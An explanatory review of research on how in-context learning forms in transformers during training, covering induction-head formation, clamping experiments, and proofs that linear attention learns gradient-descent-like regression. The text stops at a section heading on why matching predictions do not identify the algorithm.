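# How In-Context Learning Beyond Copying Forms During Training

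## In-context learning, copying, and what counts as explaining how a mechanism formed

In-context learning happens when a language model gets better at a task because of examples or other text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a large model will usually continue with the French for the fourth. Researchers noted this ability in GPT-2, and it became widely known with GPT-3 in 2020 because it lets one model do many different jobs without retraining.

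In-context learning appears without being programmed, during the stage of training when the model's only objective is to predict the next piece of text. Researchers still know little about how most forms of it appear. Copying is the best-studied exception, and several groups have traced how the components that copy earlier text forward arise. Their work gives a standard for judging claims about richer abilities, such as fitting a line to numbers in the prompt or working out which task a handful of examples have in common.

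Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them, and the running total at a given token is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token up to that point. The closer the query matches a key, the more weight the corresponding value gets in the sum that the head adds to the residual stream. Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Developers often save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, partway through training. Researchers can run the same test on each checkpoint to see when something changed.

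### How an induction head copies

The copying mechanism is the induction circuit, which usually consists of two attention heads in different layers. Based only on the prompt *red fox ran red*, the most likely next token is *fox*. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The residual stream at *fox* then encodes both the current token, *fox*, and the previous one, *red*. In the later layer, the induction head's query at the final *red* encodes "red", while its keys encode the preceding token at each position, so the best match is at *fox*. The head copies *fox* to the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

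The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, could therefore test for induction heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens followed by a repeat of it. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raised the probability of that token (copying). This definition is behavioural, so heads with different internal mechanisms can satisfy it.

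### The window in which copying appears

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, compared checkpoints from 34 transformers, the smallest with one layer and the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They wanted a measure of in-context learning that did not depend on a choice of task, and they took it from the loss, the quantity that training reduces and that measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model that makes good use of context should predict late tokens better than early ones. The token-loss difference is

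$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss on the $i$-th token of a text. The unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct 500th token gets, on geometric average, about one and a half times the probability of the correct 50th.

Olsson and colleagues called this measure the in-context learning score and subtracted in the opposite order. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, proposed the name "token-loss difference" after finding that the measure does not track few-shot accuracy (how often a model gives the right answer after a few examples). Few-shot accuracy depends more on function vector heads, whose output encodes the task. The results about induction heads below concern the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy.

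In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4, and stayed there. Olsson and colleagues place this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in their main account, and at 1 to 3 billion for the small models in their technical details. The prefix-matching scores of individual heads rose sharply in the same window, and the models' handling of repeated text changed too. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier cases of "Mrs" had led to "Dursley". A copying mechanism would produce exactly this error. One-layer models, in which two heads cannot combine across layers, developed neither induction heads nor much of a token-loss difference.

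Two things that happen together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the window may be when a model first becomes able to combine layers, so that induction heads and several unknown mechanisms form at once. Their largest models had only about 15 checkpoints each, too few to separate events that are close together. A constant score after the window also does not prove that the mechanism stays the same. The loss on the 50th token keeps falling, and a further gain of the same size from a lower starting loss may require new mechanisms.

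They therefore changed the architecture. An induction head needs keys that carry information about the preceding token, which is the whole reason for the first head. In a "smeared key" model, each head $h$ gets this information directly, through a blend of two neighbouring keys:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h,$$

where $\alpha^h$ is a trainable number and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If induction heads produce the gain, one-layer models should now show it, and two-layer models should show it sooner. Both things happened. The comparison also disposes of a worry about the training schedule: in the small models the learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps the window, but smeared-key models and their controls had the same schedule and still differed.

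The smeared-key experiment is good evidence for small models but weaker evidence for large ones, because the smeared-key models had only one or two layers. Smearing would also help any other computation that needs a token together with its predecessor, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they disabled a head and measured how much worse the model performed. In small models without MLPs, nearly all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

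### Taking the circuit apart while it forms

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why the change is so sudden, using two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each prompt contained two images, each followed by a label, then a third image that matched one of the first two. The model had to give the matching image's label. Labels were assigned at random in every prompt, so memorizing which label belonged to which image didn't help. Accuracy first stuck at 50 percent, which a model can reach by splitting its probability between the two labels in the prompt, then jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

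A toy problem suggests how a jump can come from smooth parts. Suppose training must find three vectors whose product matches a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\bigl(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\bigr)^2.$$

The gradient for $a$ contains the factor $b_j c_k$. If all three vectors start near zero, that factor is tiny and $a$ barely moves. The same holds for $b$ and $c$, so the loss plateaus. As the vectors grow, they enlarge each other's gradients, and the loss drops suddenly. But if we fix $b$ and $c$ at their final values, $a$ approaches its target along a smooth exponential curve.

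Singh and colleagues applied this to the transformer by "clamping". From the first training step, they held some of the network's activations (the numbers that its components pass on) at the values a finished circuit would give, and let the remaining parts learn. They did this for the circuit around one second-layer head. A smooth curve under clamping suggests that the part still learning has no hidden sub-parts whose learning depends on one another.

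| Fixed from the start | Still to learn | Course of the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Plateau and drop of similar shape |
| Whole first-layer operation | Second-layer matching, copying | Drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Matching, across both layers | Copying | Smooth exponential |
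| Copying | Matching, across both layers | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First-layer operation and copying | Second-layer matching | Close to exponential |

This yields three sub-circuits: one that carries the previous token forward, one that matches the query to the right key, and one that copies the label to the output. Copying is not always easy to learn, although earlier work concentrated on the first two sub-circuits and treated copying as easy. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, the abrupt change came later because matching took longer to learn, while copying was unaffected. Increasing the number of labels also delayed the change, but because copying took longer to learn. The two delays look much the same without the clamps.

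They also found a good deal of redundancy among the eight heads in the second layer, all of which came to behave like induction heads to some degree. Disabling the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, yet that head on its own reached 98 percent. Training with only one second-layer head also worked, whichever head it was, though the jump came later. Researchers who remove one head and see no damage can therefore overlook a head that does the job well. These results all come from a very small model with two examples per prompt, and it is unknown whether the same three parts determine the timing in a language model.

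In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent moves the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer within only 19 dimensions. In experiments, they observed that three of these dimensions make up the induction head. They also proved that, when only those three can change, copying to the output emerges first, then matching, then attention to the previous token, and that the total time this takes grows with the square of the number of examples in the prompt.

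### How a mechanism works and how it came about

The description of *red fox ran red* and the account of the abrupt window explain different things about the same heads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological aspects of explanation, which trace the causal history of an event, from constitutive aspects, which concern the internal mechanisms behind its nature. Carl Craver took up the constitutive side in a 2007 book. A constitutive explanation shows how a thing has its capacities by describing its parts and their organization. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an explanation of how people encode episodic memories is constitutive, while an explanation of how people come to have such memories at all is etiological and includes the growth of the hippocampus and a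 child's interactions with its parents.

For a neural network, the etiological explanation is a formation account, which explains how training produced a mechanism. Researchers can have the constitutive explanation without it, as they do for some induction heads in GPT-2. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that these heads use a different method, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies that occurrence's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there. The steps are clear enough, and one precondition is known. The method needs position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 adds and the models in their own study do not. But they did not follow GPT-2 through training, so we don't know why it formed this method alongside or in place of the usual one, or which part came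 first. More work on the finished weights might not settle these questions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that ablating a head in a final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not whether the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

### Four kinds of evidence about formation

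The studies of induction heads drew on four kinds of evidence, and work on other forms of in-context learning draws on the same four.

Timing evidence records when an ability appears, and collecting it requires only a series of checkpoints and a test. It can rule out an explanation, because a mechanism that forms after an ability cannot have caused its first appearance. Confirming an explanation is harder, because several changes can happen at the same time. In the training window that Olsson and colleagues found, induction heads form, the token-loss difference rises, and every other circuit that depends on combining layers may form too.

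Component tracing gives a closer look by following particular heads or weights across checkpoints to establish what changes and in which order. Inferring from this order that an earlier change caused a later one is risky. For example, researchers have often used attention to the previous token as a sign that an induction head is about to form, yet when Singh and colleagues supplied that attention in perfect form from the start, the plateau and the drop still occurred. Researchers also generally choose what to trace by looking at the finished mechanism, so they may miss a part that helped build the circuit and then disappeared.

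The direct way to test a supposed cause is to intervene on training, by removing the cause or supplying it early, and see what happens to the ability. The experiments with smeared keys and clamped activations both do this. Such a test cannot by itself show how an unaltered run proceeds. Clamping gives the network a finished component, which ordinary training never does. And if the ability still forms without a supposed cause, that cause may still have contributed in the original run. Similarly, any one of the eight second-layer heads could take over a job that the strongest head did when all of them were present.

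None of this explains why gradient descent should build the mechanism. A derivation does, by showing that the equations of training lead to it, but only under simplifying assumptions. Muşat and colleagues start all weights at zero, average over the entire data distribution at every step, and keep each layer's output in separate coordinates, whereas a real transformer adds them together. To derive the order of emergence, they also hold 16 of the 19 dimensions at zero. Their labels are random vectors rather than choices from a fixed set, so the derivation can't reproduce the delay that Singh and colleagues found with more labels. A proof of this sort establishes that training can produce an induction head in a certain way, but finding out whether it did so in a model of 13 billion parameters requires measurement.

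### What copying cannot do

A task is extractive if its answer appears in the prompt and abstractive if it does not. Extractive tasks can be quite demanding. For example, Olsson and colleagues wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the digit depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. An induction head in their 40-layer model placed about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Those lines ended with the correct digit, so after matching the pattern, the head only had to copy the digit.

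In the prompt *hot: cold, tall: short, open:*, the answer is *closed*. An induction head matching on the colon will raise the probability of *cold* and *short*, because they followed earlier colons. Better matching would not help, because a head that only copies can only promote tokens already in the prompt, and *closed* is not there. Something else in the model has to turn *open* into its opposite.

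Induction heads may still contribute to such tasks. Olsson and colleagues examined one head that was active in translation and attended to the word in the English or French sentence that corresponded to the next German word. On random text it scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally, and they guessed that later layers process its output further. The head seems to find the right place as an induction head would, but the answer doesn't seem to be produced by induction. Researchers have also suppressed copying during pretraining to learn how much other abilities depend on it. A still simpler abstractive task is to predict a number $y$ for a new $x$ from pairs $(x, y)$ in the prompt. The right number will almost never be among those given, so the model has to calculate it.

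## Mathematical derivations: how training can produce a step of gradient descent

In-context linear regression turns this kind of calculation into a task simple enough for proofs. Each prompt has its own hidden weight vector $w$ with $D$ entries. The prompt contains $N$ example pairs and a query $x_q$,

$$(x_1, y_1),\ (x_2, y_2),\ \dots,\ (x_N, y_N),\ x_q, \qquad y_i = w^\top x_i,$$

and the model has to output $w^\top x_q$. In the standard version, the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which records how much they vary in each direction. The entries of $w$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one. Training minimizes the squared error averaged over all such prompts,

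$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat y_q - w^\top x_q)^2\bigr],$$

where $\hat y_q$ is the model's output. Because $w$ changes with every prompt, a model gains nothing by storing one particular $w$. It has to store a procedure for estimating $w$ from the examples.

Gradient descent is one such procedure, which starts with an estimate of zero and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most reduces the error on the examples. There can therefore be two gradient descents. The outer one trains the transformer's weights over many prompts. The inner one, if it exists, changes only an estimate of $w$ within a single forward pass. The derivations below concern whether the outer one leads to the inner one.

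### One attention layer as one gradient step

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the function that turns match scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A linear attention layer multiplies each example's value by its raw match score and adds up the results. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to set such a layer's weights so that its output equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

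Each token holds a whole pair, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query token is $(x_q, 0)$. The key and query weights pass on only the $x$ part, so the match score between example $i$ and the query is $x_i^\top x_q$. The value weights pass on only $y_i$, scaled by a constant $\eta/N$. The sum over the examples is

$$\hat y_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, x_i^\top x_q .$$

Now take gradient descent on the same examples. For an estimate $\hat w$, the squared error and its gradient are

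$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (\hat w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (\hat w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

At $\hat w = 0$ the gradient is $-\frac1N\sum y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives the estimate $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum y_i x_i$, and applying this to $x_q$ gives the formula for the attention layer.

For example, let $\eta = 1$ and let the hidden vector be $w = (2, 1)$, with examples $x_1 = (1, 0)$, $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (1, 1)$, $y_2 = 3$. The query is $(2, 1)$, so the right answer is 5. In the attention layer, the match scores are 2 and 3 and the values are $y_1/2 = 1$ and $y_2/2 = 1.5$, so the output is $2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 1.5 = 6.5$. One gradient step gives the estimate $\frac12\bigl(2\,(1,0) + 3\,(1,1)\bigr) = (2.5, 1.5)$, which also predicts 6.5 for the query.

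The two calculations give the same wrong prediction because the inputs overlap and the sum counts their shared direction twice. Least squares corrects for this by multiplying $\sum y_i x_i$ by the inverse of $\sum x_i x_i^\top$, which recovers the weights $(2, 1)$. A single layer of linear attention cannot apply this correction, because the inverse differs from prompt to prompt and the layer's output is at most a quadratic function of the example inputs. More layers can bring the prediction closer. If a second and a third layer each repeat the operation on the remaining errors, the prediction moves from 6.5 to 4.5 and then to 5.125.

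Von Oswald and colleagues called trained transformers of this kind mesa-optimizers, a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for a learned model that itself runs an optimization. A single layer is simpler than the term suggests. It has no loop and computes no error, and its formula also describes kernel smoothing, which adds up known answers weighted by how similar their inputs are to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this second reading but argue that it seems adequate only for a single layer, since a stack of layers can keep reducing the remaining error. Experiments are needed to show whether trained transformers do this.

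### From possible weights to trained weights

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not explain how a model would come to have them. An explanation also requires showing that these weights have the lowest loss and that training reaches them.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the lowest-loss weights for one layer of linear attention carry out one preconditioned step. Preconditioning replaces the single learning rate with a matrix, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. The best layer predicts

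$$\hat y_q = \Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} \Gamma^{-1} x_q, \qquad \Gamma = \Lambda + \frac{1}{N}\bigl(\Lambda + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\, I\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the total variance of the inputs. With long prompts $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$, and the layer divides by the average covariance of the inputs because it cannot work out the covariance of the prompt at hand. With short prompts the other term shortens the step. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, the matrix reduces to a plain learning rate of $1/(1 + (D+1)/N)$. For inputs with ten entries this is 0.48 with ten examples and 0.99 with a thousand.

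Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, reached a similar result for data with noise in $y$. They showed that the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied estimate of $w$ and the ridge regression estimate. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and it is the best possible predictor here. The layer can't express ridge regression, so the loss is lowest at the closest estimate the layer can express, which is one step of gradient descent.

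They then replaced the linear rule behind $y$ with nonlinear ones, including neural networks with random weights. The optimal layer still performed one step of gradient descent on a *linear* model. The gradient step therefore reflects the limits of the layer as much as the task, because a layer that can only form sums of $y_i\, x_i^\top x_q$, up to a fixed matrix, will look like gradient descent on almost any task.

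Neither theorem shows that training reaches the minimum. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent could stall first. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that Ahn and colleagues identified the optimal parameters without proving convergence to them. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that, for one layer, gradient flow converges to the global minimum, where the layer makes exactly the prediction above. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

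Their theorem depends on the initialization. The value matrix starts at zero except in the one entry that maps $y$ to the prediction, and the key-query matrix starts at zero except in the block that compares one $x$ with another. The nonzero entries must also be small. This initialization keeps the two matrices balanced as they grow, which the proof needs, but it also means that labels are already assigned to the values and inputs to the keys, as in von Oswald's construction. Training still has to learn $\Gamma^{-1}$ and the right scale, but not this assignment, which is arguably the more interesting part of forming such a mechanism.

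The same paper shows that the resulting procedure works for any $w$, including ones far larger than those in training, and approaches the best linear fit on prompts with a nonlinear rule. But it fails when the distribution of the inputs changes, because $\Gamma$ is fixed in the weights. Suppose that all inputs in a long test prompt are twice as large as in training. The average of $y_i x_i$ is then four times as large, but the stored $\Gamma^{-1}$ doesn't change, so the prediction is four times the right answer. Least squares would be unaffected. Varying the covariance from prompt to prompt during training did not fix the problem for one linear layer, though Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that larger, nonlinear transformers handled it better.

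The excess error also depends on the length of the training prompts. Ignoring factors that depend on the dimension and covariance, it is at most of order $1/N_{\text{test}} + 1/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of examples per prompt in training and $N_{\text{test}}$ the number at test time. Adding examples to the test prompt shrinks only the first term, so the error from training on short prompts remains.

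### Why the loss stalls and then drops

A convergence theorem gives the end point of training but not its course. The simplest case that shows the course has inputs that are single numbers with variance one, and very long prompts. The average of $y_i x_i = w x_i^2$ is then just $w$. Let $a$ be the layer's value weight and $b$ its key-query weight. The layer outputs $ab\,w x_q$ where the right answer is $w x_q$, and half the average squared error is $(1-ab)^2/2$. Under gradient flow,

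$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab).$$

If both weights start at the same value $s$, they stay equal. The loss is then $(1-s^2)^2/2$, and the product $u = s^2$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u).$$

This is the equation for logistic growth, familiar from populations that grow in proportion to their size until they run out of room. Starting from $u = 0.0001$, it gives these values:

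| Time | $u$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.002 |

It takes about 3.5 time units for $u$ to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. If $u$ starts a hundred times smaller, the time to reach 0.1 grows by 2.3 units, but going from 0.1 to 0.9 takes as long as before. As in the earlier toy problem with three vectors, the plateau disappears if $b$ is held at its final value from the start.

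The same process drives training at time 1 and time 4. Relative to its current size, $u$ grows fastest at the beginning, when the loss hardly changes. A plateau followed by a sudden drop can therefore occur without a special cause, such as a new mechanism switching on or a change in the data.

### One drop or several

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extended this analysis to inputs of any dimension and layers with several heads. It compared two ways of writing the same layer. Theorists usually merge each head's key and query weights into one matrix, because only their product affects the output, while real transformers keep them separate.

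With merged weights, the layer is mathematically identical to a two-layer linear network. The inputs to that network are all the products of one entry of the average $\frac1N\sum y_i x_i$ with one entry of $x_q$. From small starting weights, the loss stays on one plateau and then drops once. For uncorrelated inputs with variance one, and in the limit of very small starting weights, they solved the whole time course:

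$$\hat y_q(t) = g(t)\,\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} x_q .$$

Here $g(t)$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from nearly zero to $1/(1 + (D+1)/N)$, the optimal learning rate given above. With $D = 1$ and very long prompts, $g$ is exactly the $u$ in the table. Under these conditions, the layer's output has the form of a gradient step from the start of training, and training changes only the learning rate. Early on, the step is too small to reduce the loss much, so someone who watched only the loss might think the layer acquired its algorithm when the loss dropped.

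Separate keys and queries lead to a different history. In the simplest version, each head $h$ contributes a product of three quantities, a value weight $v_h$, a key vector $k_h$ and a query vector $q_h$:

$$\hat y_q = \sum_h v_h \Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} k_h\, q_h^\top x_q .$$

A head of this kind can handle only one direction of the input at a time. Starting from small weights, one head grows until its key and query vectors line up with the direction in which the inputs vary most, and the loss drops. The loss then plateaus until another head does the same for the direction with the next-largest variance, and so on. The time a head needs is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the variance along its direction, so a direction with a quarter of the variance takes sixteen times as long.

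In one of their simulations, the inputs had four entries and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along the four main directions. Their formula for the plateaus gives the following losses:

| Directions learned | Loss with very long prompts | Loss with 31 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.14 |

The ability to do regression in context grows in stages, and the model has a usable algorithm at each one. A model stopped on one of the middle plateaus approximately performs principal component regression, which fits a linear rule using only the directions of greatest variance.

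The length of the plateaus also depends differently on the size of the starting weights in the two versions. With separate keys and queries, a small weight of size $v$ grows at a rate proportional to $v^2$, because each factor's gradient contains the product of the other two. Halving the starting size therefore roughly doubles the first plateau, whereas with merged weights it only adds a fixed amount of time. In simulations with much larger starting weights, the plateaus vanished in both versions and the loss followed a smooth exponential decay. Intermediate sizes gave loss curves that mixed the two shapes, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues compare to the curves that Olsson and colleagues saw in language models.

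Both versions end with the same function, so even a complete description of the finished layer, including every entry in $\Gamma^{-1}$, wouldn't show whether its ability arrived in one drop in the loss or in $D$ drops. Merging the key and query weights changes how the ability forms, even though it leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. The convergence proof of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett uses merged weights, so it can't be evidence about the number of stages in an ordinary transformer.

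The sequence also depends on the rank of each head's keys and queries and on the optimizer. With higher-rank keys and queries, a head can handle several directions, so long plateaus occur only when a new head has to start growing. Once a head's value weight has grown, it enlarges the gradients for the head's remaining keys and queries, which then grow quickly. With eight directions, there are eight clear plateaus at rank one, four at rank two and two at rank four. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives that an idealized form of Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of a weight matrix's update across directions, makes linear-attention heads learn at the same time rather than one after another.

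The evidence for the staged sequence is weaker than the evidence for the single drop. Zhang, Singh and colleagues proved that when keys and queries are separate, there are $2^D$ possible stopping points, one for each subset of directions. Their claim that training visits only $D + 1$ of these, in order of variance, rests partly on an assumed form for the weights, which they propose based on derivations and simulations. This assumption reduces each stage to a single equation, whose solutions closely match the simulated weights. For softmax attention they have only simulations, which also showed one drop with merged weights and several with separate ones. Barez and colleagues caution that the link between this type of staged learning and the specialization of heads has not been fully established in realistic transformers.

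### Heads with a softmax

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, did prove a result for softmax attention. In their version of the task, $y$ is a vector, and after a suitable rotation it splits into blocks, each a separate regression task. The model is one attention layer with at least as many heads as there are tasks. They showed that gradient flow passes through three phases. During the warm-up, the loss falls slowly while each head begins to specialize slightly in one task. In the brief emergence phase, each head comes to handle a single task, the heads stop interfering with each other, and the loss falls sharply. In the convergence phase, the weights approach their final values.

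During the warm-up, the allocation of tasks to heads builds up while the loss is nearly flat, so the heads don't start out interchangeable and then suddenly divide the work. In the example that Chen and colleagues plot, with three heads and three tasks, the starting weights determine which head ends up with which task. Dividing the tasks also reduces the error. When there are as many heads as tasks, the error of the best single head is the trained layer's error multiplied by the number of heads.

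This proof also relies on a favorable initialization, in which each head's key weights equal its query weights and the weight matrices are already aligned with the directions that define the tasks. Gradient flow then only needs to change how strongly each head weighs each task. The theorem does not cover how heads would learn these directions from random weights.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that gradient-based training of softmax layers from random weights consistently produced two patterns. The key-query weights became diagonal and homogeneous, so a head compares two inputs entry by entry and weights the entries equally. The output weights came to act only on the label, and they summed to zero across the heads.

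The cancellation makes sense if one works out what a softmax does to small match scores. If the score of example $i$ is $c\,x_i^\top x_q$ with small $c$, its attention weight is approximately

$$\frac1N\Bigl(1 + c\,(x_i - \bar x)^\top x_q\Bigr),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input. The head's output is therefore the plain average of the labels plus a term that looks like a gradient step. The average is of no use here. A second head with $-c$ in place of $c$ and the opposite sign on its output cancels the average and doubles the useful term. What remains is a gradient step with the average input subtracted, which fits the paper's description of the learned procedure as a "debiased" gradient descent predictor. It also explains why softmax attention needs at least two heads for a job that linear attention can do with one.

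### How much the assumptions carry

Nearly all of these proofs depend heavily on the starting weights. Lu, Lu and Nowicki (2024), in *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning*, point out that earlier proofs of convergence cover a range of initial conditions. They derive the equations for gradient flow in full generality, including saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. In an extreme case, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) starts the key and query matrices as small multiples of the identity, so the directions they act on never change and training only rescales each one independently. This makes the equations easy to solve, but it also means that the model never has to learn the directions.

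The theorems also average over infinitely many prompts, each with a new $w$. There is no finite set of tasks to memorize, so the theorems cannot describe competition between memorizing and in-context learning. Some derivations, including *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), treat the number of training tasks as finite. Even with unlimited prompts, the layer partly learned to answer from its weights, without using the examples, when Zhang, Singh and colleagues drew $w$ from other distributions.

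The constructions also simplify the prompt format by putting $x_i$ and $y_i$ together in one token, whereas language models receive inputs and answers as separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that an additional attention layer can merge them by copying each answer onto the token before it, which resembles the first half of an induction circuit. When they trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, the first layer became sensitive to neighbouring tokens shortly before the loss fell to the level of one gradient step. The model reached this level only when the first layer had a softmax, and the time it took varied widely between random seeds. Copying may therefore be a step towards regression as well as an alternative to it, although the order of events in a few runs doesn't establish that one caused the other.

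Language models learn to predict every next token, not just one final answer. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed sequences in which each vector equals a hidden matrix times the previous vector, so the model must infer the matrix as it goes along. They proved that gradient flow trains one layer of linear attention to perform a step of gradient descent if the data distribution satisfies a certain condition. Otherwise, the trained layer does not in general perform plain gradient descent.

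The largest gap concerns depth. One step of gradient descent gives a crude estimate, and the idea that transformers learn by gradient descent becomes interesting only if later layers take further steps. The available theorems for multiple layers describe the loss, not the path of training. Ahn and colleagues restricted each layer's weights to the sparse form of the one-layer solution. For two layers with symmetric weights and uncorrelated inputs, they proved that the minimum corresponds to two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they showed only that a sequence of preconditioned steps is a critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero. This may be a minimum or a saddle that training passes by. Mahankali and colleagues note that even this claim is slightly too strong, because the proof finds weights of the right form with an arbitrarily small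 gradient, but not a gradient of exactly zero.

When Ahn and colleagues loosened the restriction on the weights, they found a critical point with a somewhat different algorithm. Each layer takes a gradient step and also transforms the inputs to make their variance more even, which improves the next step. For uncorrelated inputs this is GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had fitted to trained multi-layer models. In experiments with three layers, the trained weights had the predicted structure and the loss at the critical points was close to zero, so these points may well be global minima. If they are, we would know what the best deep linear transformer computes on this task, but not how gradient descent gets there or in what order the layers learn their steps.

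## Comparisons of trained models with gradient descent

The theorems about deep transformers do not show whether ordinary training produces transformers that implement a series of gradient steps. If trained models estimate $w$ in some other way, there is no gradient-descent mechanism whose origin needs explaining. Several groups have looked for such a mechanism by comparing trained models with textbook algorithms, using small transformers trained on regression as well as language models.

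### How closely regression transformers match known methods

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on prompts of up to 40 examples, with 20 entries in each input. They scaled the squared error so that always answering zero would give an error of 1. The model's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, the fewest from which least squares can recover $w$ exactly, and 0.0006 with 40.

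Stored weight vectors cannot explain this, because even the best of the 32 million used in training would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. Garg and colleagues also estimated $w$ by the average of $y_i x_i$, which is one step of gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of one. This estimate had a far higher error than the model, so a deep transformer does more than the single step that the theorems derive for one layer.

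In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues compared a 16-layer model with several standard methods. For almost any number of examples, its predictions differed from those of least squares by a squared error of less than 0.01. The inputs had eight entries, so with fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit perfectly. In those cases, the model's predictions agreed with those of the shortest such vector. When the training prompts had noisy labels, the model's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

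The closest match also depended on depth. Of the methods Akyürek and colleagues tried, one step of gradient descent came closest to models with one layer, ridge regression to models with two to four layers, and least squares to models with eight or more. They add that the one-layer fit was poor in absolute terms, so it is not strong confirmation of the theorems about linear attention.

Von Oswald and colleagues studied attention-only models, which are closer to the theory, and reported strong evidence that training on simple regression tasks produces their construction. They compared both predictions and sensitivities (the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query). In linear regression, this derivative is the model's implied estimate of $w$, so comparing it is a stricter test than checking a few predictions. In deep models, they identified the algorithm as GD++ rather than plain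 gradient descent.

### Why matching predictions do not identify the algorithm

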